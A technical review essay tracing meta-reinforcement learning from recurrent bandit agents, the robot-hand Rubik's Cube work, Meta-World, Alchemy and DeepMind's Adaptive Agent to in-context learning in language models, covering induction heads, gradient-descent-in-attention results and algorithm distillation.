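In each lifetime, the agent faced a new network of five variables. Each variable was the sum of its causes, each added or subtracted, plus a little noise. One variable without causes stayed hidden. The agent, an LSTM with 192 units, had four steps to gather information. The experimenters then set one of the four visible variables to −5, and the agent chose a visible variable, whose value was its reward. On average, a random choice earns −1.25 and avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To earn more than that, the agent has to predict which variables the change will push up. Dasgupta and colleagues froze the weights and tested the agents on 408 networks whose structures had not appeared in training.

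They trained agents under three conditions:

- *Observation.* The agent picked a variable and saw a case in which that variable happened to be 5. It earned more than a calculation that knew all the correlations perfectly but treated them as causes (p = 6 × 10⁻⁵). The advantage appeared only when the variable in the final question had causes of its own, which is where correlations mislead.
- *Intervention.* The agent set the variable to 5 itself, which cut it off from its causes. Overall this helped only marginally (p = 0.06), but it helped clearly when a hidden common cause was at work (p = 10⁻⁵), where observation alone is generally not enough.
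- *Counterfactuals.* The final question was what would have happened on the previous step under a different intervention, with the same noise. Agents trained on this question earned more than the intervention agents (p = 2 × 10⁻⁵), and only when several variables tied for the highest expected value, so that the noise decided between them.

The advantages appear only where causal reasoning should help, which is better evidence of such reasoning than a high average score. The evidence that the agents learned to design experiments is weaker. In all three conditions, agents that chose their own variables beat agents that chose at random. But four random picks from four variables cover all of them only 9% of the time, and without noise, setting each variable once is enough to work out the network. The agents may have learned little more than to avoid picking the same variable twice. A comparison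 with agents that set each variable once in a fixed order would have settled this.

### A robot hand that adapts

OpenAI used the method to control a physical robot. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM with 1,024 units to handle the cube with a five-fingered robot hand. A standard program chose the sequence of moves, and the network only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. The network trained entirely in simulation, on about 13,000 years of experience.

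No simulator matches a real hand and cube exactly, so the researchers varied the simulated physics, including friction, gravity and the size of the cube. Their *automatic domain randomization* starts with a single simulated environment. It repeatedly sets one physical parameter to the edge of its current range and measures the network's performance there. The range grows if performance is good and shrinks if it is poor. By the end of training, gravity varied between 6 and 14 m/s². The researchers wanted the environments to be so diverse that the network could not memorize a solution for each and would have to infer the physics as it acted.

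Akkaya and colleagues describe their approach as a direct descendant of RL², but the inputs they list for the network include neither the last action nor the reward. Wang's bandit agents dropped to chance performance without the reward. The robot hand's network doesn't need the reward because its input includes the goal, but it does have to learn how the hand and cube will respond. The researchers therefore use "meta-learning" in a narrow sense, to mean learning the dynamics of the environment during use, which engineers call system identification.

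The real robot hand had ten attempts at a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving the cube. Using a cube with internal sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the best network completed at least half of the sequence in six attempts, including two in which it completed all of it. With cameras alone, it reached the halfway point twice and never finished. The best network averaged 26.8 moves, compared with 1.8 for a network trained with manually chosen randomization ranges, but it had trained for months instead of two weeks. With equal training, automatic randomization averaged 3.8. Its advantage with equal training was more convincing on the simpler task of turning a block to given orientations, where it averaged 13.3 successful turns, compared with 2.7 for manually chosen ranges.

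To find out whether the network really learned during use, Akkaya and colleagues interfered with it in simulation. They ran 10,000 trials of 50 cube flips and timed each flip. Without interference, the first flip took longest, and the time then fell by about 1.6 seconds to around 4 seconds. After the 10th and 30th flips, they introduced one of three changes:

- They wiped the LSTM's memory. The next flip took longer, and then the times fell again. Failures stayed rare, probably because the cube already lay in a good position.
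- They drew new physics at random but left the memory intact. Flips slowed down again, and the network also dropped the cube or got stuck more often, perhaps because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
- They disabled a random joint. Failures jumped and then gradually declined, but the network never quite caught up with one that had worked with a broken joint from the start.

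Akkaya and colleagues saw these results as signs of "emergent meta-learning". The memory wipe is the cleanest of the three tests, since nothing in the environment changes. But it also erases short-term information, such as how fast the cube is moving, which the network needs even if it learns nothing about the physics. The network should recover that information within a fraction of a second, so this recovery can't explain why networks controlling a hand with a joint broken from the start kept improving over all 50 flips.

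The LSTM's activations support the same conclusion. A small separate network learned to predict from them whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. Its accuracy rose from near chance at the start of a trial to over 80% within seconds. It reached only 50–60% for the cube's mass, which probably matters less for these movements. In the block task, the size predictions also improved as training covered a wider range of physics, from 68% correct for the narrowest range to 83% for the widest.

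The hand therefore adapted to physics it had not been trained on, including real-world physics. But its task was always the same, and the researchers had chosen in advance which physical properties to vary.

### New kinds of task

Most tests of meta-RL were even narrower. In a popular one, a simulated robot had to run at different speeds, and each speed counted as a task. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, objected that an agent trained on such tasks can't be expected to learn something entirely new quickly, such as opening a door when it has never seen one.

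They built 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, pushing a block and inserting a peg. The positions of objects and goals varied within each task. Agents trained on ten tasks in one test and 45 in a harder one, and both tests then evaluated them on five new tasks. The table shows success rates from an updated version of the study. PEARL is a method that summarizes an agent's experience as a probability distribution over possible tasks and passes this to the policy.

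| | 10 training tasks | 5 new tasks | 45 training tasks | 5 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | 86.9% | 35.8% | 70.0% | 33.3% |
| MAML | 44.4% | 31.6% | 40.7% | 39.9% |
| PEARL | 23.2% | 13.0% | 14.5% | 22.0% |

RL² was by far the best on the training tasks but lost more than half of that performance on new ones, as one would expect from the Bayesian account. Positions vary endlessly, so the network can learn a general procedure for finding them, but it has only ten examples of what a task can be. If it treats those ten as the only possibilities, it does very well on them and worse on any other kind. Training on 45 kinds of task did not help RL² with new ones, though the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

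We can't tell from the table which method generalizes best. In *Meta-World+*, McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found that someone had changed the benchmark's reward functions without documenting it. In the pick-and-place task, the old rewards reached about 1,200 per step and the new ones 10, and published studies had compared results across the two versions. When McLean and colleagues reran the methods, they found no statistical difference between RL² and MAML under the current rewards. The methods' weak performance on new tasks is a more reliable finding than their ranking.

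### Hidden rules

A low score on Meta-World is hard to interpret because nobody knows what the best possible learner would achieve. The best possible performance is known for bandits, but they have little structure to discover. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) designed a video game that has a rich structure and for which the best possible performance can be computed.

The player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron to collect points. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15. Each lifetime has ten rounds, with three stones and twelve potions in each. The "chemistry", which determines what the potions do and which stones are valuable, stays the same for a lifetime and then changes. There are 167,424 chemistries, but they all follow the same principles. A stone's possible appearances form the corners of a cube, and each colour of potion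 moves stones along the cube's edges in one direction. Potions also come in pairs with opposite effects, such as red and green. A player who knows this and sees a red potion make a stone larger can infer that a green one will make stones smaller.

DeepMind tested two strong agents, trained with the RL algorithms IMPALA and V-MPO. The V-MPO agent had a transformer memory.

| Player | Average score |
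|---|---|
| Random potions until a stone is worth 15 | 145.7 |
| IMPALA | 140.2 |
| V-MPO | 156.2 |
| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| Player told the chemistry | 288.5 |

The ideal observer knows the principles, tracks which chemistries are still possible and searches for the best sequence of actions. It scores only about four points less than a player who knows the chemistry from the start, because one round usually rules out most of the possibilities. The better agent closed less than 8% of the gap between the score from using potions at random and the ideal observer's score.

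The symbolic version replaced the images and hand movements with a plain list of stones and potions. The agent's score did not improve, so perception and motor control were not the main obstacle. Wang and colleagues concluded from further analysis that the agent followed a superficial strategy that ignored the hidden structure.

The outer loop may have caused this failure. Knowing what one potion does brings little reward until the agent can also generalize from it and plan several moves ahead, while using potions at random already earns about half of the maximum. Training may have settled on random use for the same reason that it settled on the safe arm in Norman and Clune's bandit. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports large improvements on symbolic Alchemy from an agent that learns a model of the game with a transformer and uses it to search ahead. This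 result fits the explanation, because the agent's designers built planning in instead of relying on the outer loop to discover it.

### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, was the most ambitious attempt to get past these failures without built-in planning. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how AdA trained in a simulated 3D world where a program generated a vast range of tasks. In many of them, the agent had to experiment to find out what happens when certain objects touch. It had several attempts at each task, and its transformer memory carried over between attempts, as in RL².

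The researchers compared AdA with human players on 30 new hand-designed tasks. Both improved with more attempts. On most of the tasks, AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the human scores, especially over the first few attempts. The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale refers to this rate of improvement. One version of the comparison rescaled each group's scores by its own maximum to remove systematic differences between the agent and the people. AdA had also trained in the world where the new tasks took place, and the human players had spent far less time exploring it.

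The team used ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time, to trace this adaptation to three factors: a huge and varied set of tasks, a large attention-based memory, and a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Adaptation also improved with larger networks and longer memories. Hoppmann and Scholz also consider distillation, in which a new network first learns from one that has already trained, an important technique.

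The Alchemy result helps to show which of AdA's features mattered most. V-MPO also had a transformer memory and could learn from an earlier network at the start of training, but it lacked AdA's range of tasks and curriculum. The Rubik's Cube project gives separate evidence for the curriculum. Akkaya and colleagues found that training on a fixed range of physics took longer the wider the range was, and that widening the range gradually was much faster than using any of the fixed ranges. A curriculum keeps tasks easy enough while the agent is still learning to use what it finds out, the stage where the outer loop failed in the safe-arm bandit.

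These ingredients seem to be needed for meta-RL to work across a wide range of tasks, though none is necessary for meta-RL in general, since the bandit agents of 2016 had no attention and no curriculum. It is unknown how close AdA came to the best possible learner, because its world has no ideal observer like Alchemy's to compare it with.

Hoppmann and Scholz present AdA as the culmination of this line of work. They also point out that large general-purpose models increasingly show abilities that researchers once had to produce with specially designed training. They argue that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell how far these abilities are genuine meta-learning. This is hardest to judge in language models, which first learn to predict text that is not divided into tasks.

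## How far did it anticipate in-context learning in language models?

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a transformer with 175 billion weights that could often perform a task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights. A user who wanted a French translation could type several English sentences with their translations, add one more English sentence and let the model continue.

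Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, described few-shot learning in language models as meta-learning. The outer loop was ordinary training on text, and the inner loop, which they called "in-context learning", was the model's adaptation within a single sequence. They compared their method with several kinds of meta-learning and called it "most structurally similar to RL2", but said it also resembled the 2001 work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. In all three, the network adapts through its activations while a slower process sets the weights.

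### Where the idea came from

Ilya Sutskever worked on RL² with Duan and colleagues and later on GPT-3, but there is little sign that RL² led to GPT-3. Brown's team took their training method and the practice of putting examples in the prompt from GPT-2, OpenAI's previous language model. Their list of contributions credits Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, and Pranav Shyam with helping to connect the work to the meta-learning literature. The team probably made the comparison with RL² after they had developed the method.

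GPT-2 grew out of multitask learning, in which one model trains on several tasks at once. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) noted that the two most ambitious multitask projects had used only 10 and 17 combinations of dataset and objective. They doubted that anyone could design enough tasks by hand. But web pages already contain many demonstrations of tasks, such as a French sentence followed by an explanation in English. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough language model would learn to infer and perform these tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

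"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" tested GPT-2 on translation by giving it pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 did poorly, scoring 5 for English to French and 11.5 for French to English on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. The best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5 for French to English. Still, GPT-2 had seen only about 10 megabytes of French in 40 gigabytes of training text.

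This speculation is the closest thing to a prediction of GPT-3's behaviour. Nobody seems to have published a forecast before May 2020 that a language model of roughly GPT-3's size would learn new tasks from examples. The writer Gwern, whose essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* was among the most enthusiastic early responses to GPT-3, called GPT-3's meta-learning "unpredicted" and knew of nobody who had made a quantitative forecast. A lecturer in Stanford's *In-context Learning, Pt 1* (2023) remembered not believing the GPT-2 results at first. Radford's team had put "TL;DR:" after an article to get a summary, and the lecturer assumed that they must have trained the model to respond to that phrase.

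Researchers in meta-learning came close to anticipating in-context learning in language models. Ortega and colleagues argued in 2019 that training on a single stream of data could produce meta-learning that nobody planned. Matthew Botvinick, who worked on the theory of the prefrontal cortex, said in an interview quoted in Gwern's essay that "you can't avoid this happening" in a system with memory that learns from reward on a series of related tasks. Applying this to GPT-3 requires replacing reward with prediction and treating a large collection of web pages as the series of related tasks. Whether ordinary text would serve that purpose remained an open question until researchers ran the experiment.

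### A nearer ancestor

The table compares GPT-3 with RL² and with the character-naming network that Santoro and colleagues trained in 2016.

| | Santoro's network | RL² | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer objective | Predict the correct label | Maximize reward over a lifetime | Predict the next piece of text |
| Source of tasks | Designed, with labels reshuffled every episode | Designed, with random bandits, small worlds and mazes | Whatever tasks happen to occur in text |
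| Feedback in the input | Correct label, one step late | Reward for the agent's own last action | Correct answers in the examples, if there are any |
| Acts and explores | No | Yes | No, when it answers from a fixed prompt |
| Memory | External store with slots | Recurrent state of 256 numbers | Attention over up to 2,048 pieces of text |
| Breadth | New characters in one kind of task | New tasks from one family | Over two dozen language datasets and several invented tasks |

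GPT-3 is closer to Santoro's network than to RL² in the feedback it gets and in whether it has to explore. A prompt with examples contains correct answers, and the model does not choose which examples it sees, so it has no need to explore. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues likewise write in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) that few-shot prompting fits closely with the supervised meta-learning of 2016. They relate the 2016 RL agents to a different ability, reinforcement learning in context.

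This objection seems right for few-shot prompting, but it barely weakens the comparison in the GPT-3 paper, which is based on where the adaptation happens. RL², Santoro's network and the LSTMs of 2001 are alike on that point. The LSTMs also learned from correct answers, so the GPT-3 paper already names a supervised predecessor alongside RL². Meta-RL therefore anticipated the general structure of in-context learning, but it shared that structure with older supervised work. It added the demonstration that a network can learn to explore with frozen weights, an ability GPT-3 did not need for answering prompts.

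GPT-3's tasks came from its training text, a source that none of the earlier systems anticipated. Researchers in 2001 and 2016 switched functions, reshuffled labels or drew new bandits so that a network could not succeed by memorizing. OpenAI did not vary its text in this way, so facts such as Paris being the capital of France stayed largely consistent across it. A network trained on such text could in principle store those facts in its weights without learning to learn.

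### What makes ordinary text suitable

Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the properties of text that prevent this. The team included Adam Santoro and Jane Wang, who had led two of the 2016 studies. It again used handwritten characters, this time without reshuffling the labels.

A training sequence contained eight characters with their labels, followed by one more character that the network had to label. Each of about 1,600 characters kept the same label throughout training. The network could therefore store the labels in its weights, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. It could also look for the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

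In "bursty" sequences, the final character had already appeared three times. A second character also appeared three times, so that the network could not just choose the most common label. The other sequences used characters drawn at random from 1,600. The final one had appeared among the previous eight only about 0.5% of the time, so the earlier labels were almost useless.

The researchers tested the two kinds of learning separately. For in-context learning, they showed the network two new characters four times each, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, so guessing would be right half the time. For in-weights learning, they asked for the label of a familiar character that had not appeared earlier in the sequence, and guessing would almost never be right.

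Transformers were better at in-context learning when more of the training sequences were bursty. They also improved when the researchers raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images, so that each appeared less often. In-context learning needed both bursts and many characters, because bursts make copying useful and rare characters take longer to memorize.

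Two further changes had the same effect:

- *Several labels per character.* The label could differ between sequences but stayed the same within each one, as the meaning of an ambiguous word usually does within a document. This is a milder form of the reshuffling used in 2016.
- *More variation between images of the same character.* This made the task harder overall, but it hurt memorizing more than copying.

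In these experiments, every gain in in-context learning came with a loss of in-weights learning, and some networks that had started to learn in context lost the ability with more training. Language models clearly have both abilities. Chan and colleagues could produce both in one network when some characters were far more common than others. They used a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common character appears with a frequency proportional to

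1/kᵃ.

When a is 0, all characters are equally common. When a is 1 and there are 1,600 characters, the ten most common make up about 37% of all appearances and the rarer half only about 9%. With this skew, the network memorized the common characters and still learned new ones in context. The best value in this set-up was close to 1, roughly the same as for words in many languages. The match may be a coincidence, since the best value probably depends on details of the training.

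These results help explain in-context learning in GPT-3. Names, technical terms and invented words are rare in text as a whole but come in clusters, so a model that predicts a document well has to pick up their use from that document. In this respect, text is a mixture of ordinary training data and the designed sequences of 2016. Chan and colleagues showed that bursts and rare items can produce in-context learning, but they used small networks and images, so it remains a reasonable guess that the same properties produced it in GPT-3. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the results in a minimal network built only from attention.

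### Did it have to be a transformer?

Santoro's LSTM learned to name new characters in context, probably because the labels were reshuffled and it could not memorize them. Chan's recurrent networks did not learn in context on the data that worked for transformers with the same number of weights. This seems to count against any claim that the recurrent agents of 2016 anticipated GPT-3, but Chan's networks, unlike Santoro's, could always memorize. For the recurrent ones, that seems to have been easier than learning to search their memory.

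Recurrent networks can also learn in context without reshuffled labels. Xie and colleagues (2022), in *An Explanation of In-Context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, trained transformers and LSTMs on artificial text, and both learned from examples in their input. In-context learning therefore doesn't always require a transformer, but transformers develop it on a wider range of data. They also don't have to compress a long prompt into a fixed-size state, a limitation of recurrent networks that led Mishra and colleagues to add attention to meta-RL in 2017.

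### From pronouns to new tasks

Few-shot prompting may also be too narrow a picture of what language models learn to do with their input. Lampinen and colleagues define in-context learning much more broadly. Let π(oₜ, t) be the best possible policy that sees only the current observation and the time, and let π(o₁, …, oₜ) be the best one that sees everything so far. If the second has a lower expected loss L,

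E[L(π(o₁, …, oₜ))] < E[L(π(oₜ, t))],

then the task rewards the use of context, and they expect training on it to produce some kind of in-context learning.

Ordinary language is full of tasks that have to be solved from context. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the reader has to use the rest of the sentence to work out what "it" refers to. "Alex has a pet snake. Blake has a pet hamster" repeats a pattern, much as the examples in a prompt do. Even very simple recurrent networks in 1991 could use the subject of a new sentence to predict whether its verb would be singular or plural. Language models can do more complex tasks, such as following instructions and continuing series of numbers, and they improve when a prompt explains its sample answers. Some also learn later tasks in a prompt faster than earlier ones, which adds another learning loop inside the inner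 loop.

On this view, GPT-3 extended an ability that language models had always had in a weak form. The view also explains how training on text could build up complicated kinds of in-context learning. The simpler kinds are useful from the start and may supply some of the mechanisms for the complicated ones, so the outer loop did not have to learn everything at once, whereas in Alchemy it did.

The definition is so broad that it would include a network that repeats a number it saw ten steps ago. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem to make the term empty, and they respond by asking how far each ability generalizes. For example, a model may be able to tell whether "bank" means a river bank or a savings bank but be unable to learn an invented game. They also warn that a model trained on a sequence task may learn a shortcut, even if the task in principle rewards general learning.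 The 2016 agents are more informative precursors than the networks of 1991 because they learned a procedure that worked on new bandit problems and mazes, and because researchers could compare that procedure with known algorithms.

### Inferring the task

The theory of the inner algorithm also carried over from meta-RL to language models. Xie and colleagues suppose that a hidden "concept" shapes each document, for example its topic or format. To predict the next word, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones. When it reads a prompt, it infers what the examples have in common:

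p(answer | prompt) = Σ_c p(answer | c, prompt) p(c | prompt).

The sum runs over possible concepts c. The formula has the same form as the one from Ortega and colleagues, with concepts in place of tasks.

Suppose that a prompt pairs countries with cities, and that lists of capitals are nine times as common in the training text as lists of largest cities. "Germany: Berlin" and "Japan: Tokyo" fit both kinds of list, so the odds remain nine to one for capitals. The next pair is "Turkey: Istanbul". If 5% of the lists of capitals contain this mistake and 95% of the lists of largest cities have Istanbul, the probability that the prompt lists largest cities rises from 10% to about 68%. A second example of this kind, "Australia: Sydney", raises it to about 98%. The model now has good reason to continue "Brazil:" with São Paulo instead of Brasília, although the examples have taught it nothing new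 about Brazil and have only helped it identify which of two familiar kinds of list it is continuing.

Prompts join unrelated examples in a way that normal text rarely does, and a model could mistake the joins for evidence. Xie and colleagues modelled text as a mixture of hidden Markov models, processes whose hidden state changes according to fixed probabilities and produces the visible words. They proved that, under certain conditions, a perfect predictor of such text still infers the right concept from a prompt. In their experiments, the order of the examples affected the results, and a prompt without examples sometimes worked better than one with a few. Both effects also occur in large language models.

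The proof concerns ideal predictors, as did Ortega's. It describes what a model should output and leaves open how a transformer computes it.

### Copying from earlier in the text

Researchers at Anthropic, led by Catherine Olsson, described one such mechanism, the *induction head*, in 2022. This part of the attention system looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalrymple" and the latest word is "Mrs", an induction head raises the probability of "Dalrymple".

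The copying takes two steps. In one layer, an attention head adds to each position a record of the word before it, so the position of "Dalrymple" also carries the information "preceded by Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" attends to the position with that record and copies "Dalrymple". This works for names that never occurred in training because it depends on the match, not on the particular word.

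An induction head that can match similar items as well as identical ones could solve Chan's bursty sequences by finding an earlier image of the same character and copying the label that followed. This is a real but simple form of learning, close to nearest-neighbour classification. This procedure cannot explain how a model applies a rule to an input unlike any of the examples.

### One step of gradient descent by attention

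Attention can also carry out part of a well-known learning algorithm. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and others showed that one attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent. The simplest case is linear regression, where each example consists of an input xᵢ and an answer yᵢ, and the learner looks for weights w such that w·xᵢ is close to yᵢ. A gradient step on half the sum of squared errors, with step size η, changes w to

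w + η Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)xᵢ.

If w starts at zero, the new weights are η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, and the prediction for a new input x is

η Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x).

*Linear attention* leaves out the exponential and the rescaling used in ordinary attention, so with query q, keys kᵢ and values vᵢ the output is

Σᵢ (q·kᵢ)vᵢ.

If the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the ηyᵢ, the two formulas are the same.

Take the hidden rule y = 2x, with two examples, x = 1, y = 2 and x = 2, y = 4. The new input is 3, so the right answer is 6. With η = 0.1, the values are 0.2 and 0.4. The query matches the keys with strengths 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the layer outputs

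3 × 0.2 + 6 × 0.4 = 3.

Gradient descent gives the same answer. Its first step moves w from 0 to 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the answer is 1 × 3 = 3.

A second layer can take another step if the first has also subtracted its predictions from the answers in the examples. The remaining errors are 1 and 2, so the second layer adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, which raises the prediction to 4.5. A third layer would raise it to 5.25. The transformer's weights stay fixed throughout, and the w that improves exists only implicitly in the activations, as in Cotter and Conwell's 1990 construction.

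This shows that a transformer could work this way, and training does lead simple networks to do so. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), von Oswald's transformers learned to approximate gradient descent when trained on many regression tasks, and also learned more advanced procedures that correct for the curvature of the error. Kwangjun Ahn and others proved that the best single layer of linear attention performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. Ekin Akyürek and others found that trained transformers could also emulate ridge regression, a standard method that keeps the weights small.

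Akyürek hoped that this would explain a great deal. In MIT's *Solving a machine-learning mystery*, he suggests that large models contain smaller models which they train to complete a new task, and that this could account for almost all of the learning seen in them. (Some researchers called such mechanisms "mesa-optimization", a term with a stricter meaning in AI safety.)

The experiments support this less strongly than the mathematics might suggest, because they return to designed tasks, which GPT-3's training had not used. The researchers drew a new linear function for every sequence, much as Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell had drawn quadratic functions for their LSTM in 2001. The results therefore show what a transformer learns from explicit meta-training. Text contains few lists of numbers generated by a hidden linear rule, so a model trained on text may learn something quite different.

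Another reason for doubt is that language models often give different answers when the order of the examples in a prompt changes, while a gradient step summed over all the examples is the same in any order. Plain gradient descent on all the examples at once therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A model could instead take gradient steps on one example at a time, which would make order matter, or combine gradient steps with other mechanisms.

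### When a network stops choosing from a list

In 2023, Allan Raventós and others used regression to test whether a transformer infers which task it faces from those it saw in training or learns a general method. They trained transformers on fixed sets of linear functions that varied in size.

The example above shows why the two strategies differ. Suppose that training contained only the rules y = x and y = 4x. A perfect Bayesian then weights each rule w by

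exp(−Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the size of the noise. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the squared errors add up to 5 for the first rule and 20 for the second. If the noise is small, the Bayesian settles on y = x and predicts 3 for the new input, although the right answer is 6. Ridge regression considers every possible slope and predicts

x Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ / (Σᵢ xᵢ² + λ).

With a small penalty λ = 0.1, this gives 3 × 10/5.1 ≈ 5.9.

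When trained on few functions, the transformers behaved like a Bayesian whose prior contained only those functions. Above a certain number of training functions, they came close to ridge regression and could learn functions from outside the training set. Raventós and colleagues called this non-Bayesian, because a perfect Bayesian with the training set as its prior would have considered only the functions in that set, however many there were. One could equally say that the network behaved like a Bayesian with a broader prior than its training data justified.

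This is an important exception to the theory of Ortega and colleagues, which describes a network that reaches the lowest possible loss on its training tasks. These transformers fell short of that optimum and generalized better as a result, probably because a single general rule is easier to learn than a very long list. Similarly, the networks in Chan's experiments learned in context when there were too many characters to memorize easily. Training on a wide range of tasks may therefore also help a model with tasks it wasn't trained on.

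### Recognizing a task or learning it

When Brown and colleagues introduced GPT-3, they chose terms that left open whether the model learned a task from scratch in the prompt or recognized one from training. They expected this to vary by task. The ability to translate must come from training, because a few sentences cannot teach a model French, but the model could learn to use an invented word from the prompt alone.

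Their results contain examples of both. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The examples don't contain the answers to the other questions, so they must have helped mainly by showing what kind of answer to give. With examples, GPT-3 also solved every two-digit addition and over 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found only 17, so the model probably hadn't memorized the answers. But it may well have learned how to add during training and used the examples to recognize the task as addition.

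Sewon Min and others produced striking evidence for recognition in 2022. When they replaced the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones, so that a glowing film review might be labelled "negative", performance hardly fell. A bandit agent that received random rewards could not learn which arm was better. Language models evidently used the examples for something other than the link between inputs and answers. Examples with random labels still show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to lay them out, and a model that already knows how to judge a review needs little else.

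Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested the opposite case, in which recognition alone should fail. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models examples from three text-classification tasks and replaced each answer with an arbitrary string. The model might have to use one meaningless string for positive reviews and another for negative ones, a convention that almost certainly never occurred in its training data. With a few examples, the largest model performed near chance. With more examples, its score rose above 80%, and on two of the three tasks it did as well as it had with normal answers. With 32 examples, even the smallest model did well above chance. The models had therefore learned something new from the prompt.

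Li and colleagues then left the answers unchanged and consistently replaced the words of the reviews, which preserved the information needed to classify the reviews. The largest model performed at or below chance, even when the examples filled its entire input. A simple classifier that only counted words learned a little from the same examples, scoring about 50%, compared with 41% for random guessing.

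Li's group concludes that the models combine familiar tasks. LLaMA-2 can already tell whether a review is positive, and it can learn to translate "positive" into an arbitrary string, but it cannot learn to judge reviews in an unknown vocabulary. When the group tested the translation step alone, the model scored 93% and 94% on tasks with few categories but only 60% on one with more. A linear classifier was almost perfect on all of these tasks. So the model does not seem to run an ordinary statistical algorithm even for this simple step.

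Li and colleagues present these results as evidence against meta-learning. The results rule out a general-purpose learning algorithm that works equally well on any symbols, but meta-learning need not produce one, because a learned procedure usually relies on regularities in its training tasks. Wang's bandit agents did worse on independent arms after training on linked ones, and the agents on Meta-World lost much of their skill on new kinds of task. Words in normal text keep their meanings, so training on text should teach a model to rely on those meanings. The word-counting classifier also did only slightly better than guessing, so the altered reviews were hard to classify from so few examples.

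### Several mechanisms at once

By 2025, much of the research had shifted from which explanation was right to when each one applies. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a single theory of task selection and generalization to new tasks to derive how the training data affects both. The theory covers numerical tasks, though, and the paper describes the emergence of in-context learning in large language models as still poorly understood.

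Studies of networks' internals also suggest a mixture. Lampinen and colleagues cite several in which different kinds of in-context learning share parts of a network and sometimes help, sometimes hinder one another. In one of these, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose output represents a whole task, such as "give the opposite of this word". The function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot prompting, especially in larger models, and many had been induction heads earlier in training. Simple copying may therefore have been a step towards representing tasks. Another study found that instructions and examples mostly activate different function-vector heads, with some overlap.

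The gradient-descent explanation also has defenders, who have moved closer to the transformers in actual use. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) argues that networks with ordinary attention may learn to classify by *kernel* gradient descent, where a more flexible measure of similarity takes the place of the product xᵢ·x. *Learning without training* (2025) starts from a piece of algebra. Let a be the output of an attention layer without the examples in the prompt, and d the change that the examples cause. If the next layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, then

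W(a + d) = (W + ΔW)a, with ΔW = (Wd)aᵀ/‖a‖².

Including the examples in the prompt therefore has exactly the same effect on this step as leaving them out and changing the weights by ΔW. This is a precise version of the idea that a prompt works like a small, temporary round of training. But the equation holds for any W, including the random weights of an untrained network, for which the change would be useless. Explaining in-context learning requires showing why training produces weights for which ΔW improves the answers.

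Most of the exact results still come from small networks and artificial tasks. *Learning without training* notes that work on gradient descent in standard transformers has largely dealt with prompts made of input-answer pairs, whereas models in everyday use mostly receive instructions, documents and conversations. Nobody has yet shown that a large language model uses gradient descent, Bayesian inference or any other single algorithm for all of these.

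## Can language models learn from reward within their context?

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, a model's input contains its own past actions and the resulting rewards, instead of examples with correct answers. The model has to find good actions by trial and error while its weights stay fixed. The 2016 agents learned to do this because the outer loop rewarded them for it. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, and it was unclear whether they could learn the same skill that way.

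### Imitating a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, showed that it can if the data come from an agent that is still learning. In Algorithm Distillation, an ordinary RL algorithm first learns each of many tasks from scratch by changing its weights. The researchers save the whole learning history for each task, from the first clumsy attempts to mastery. A transformer then learns to predict each recorded action from the history before it, by minimizing

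L(θ) = −Σ_M Σₜ log π_θ(aₜ | Hₜ),

where M runs over the training tasks and Hₜ is everything the recorded agent had observed, done and earned by step t. Since the recorded agent gets better over time, the transformer has to predict improvement. On a new task, its own actions and rewards take the place of the recorded ones, and it continues the pattern with frozen weights.

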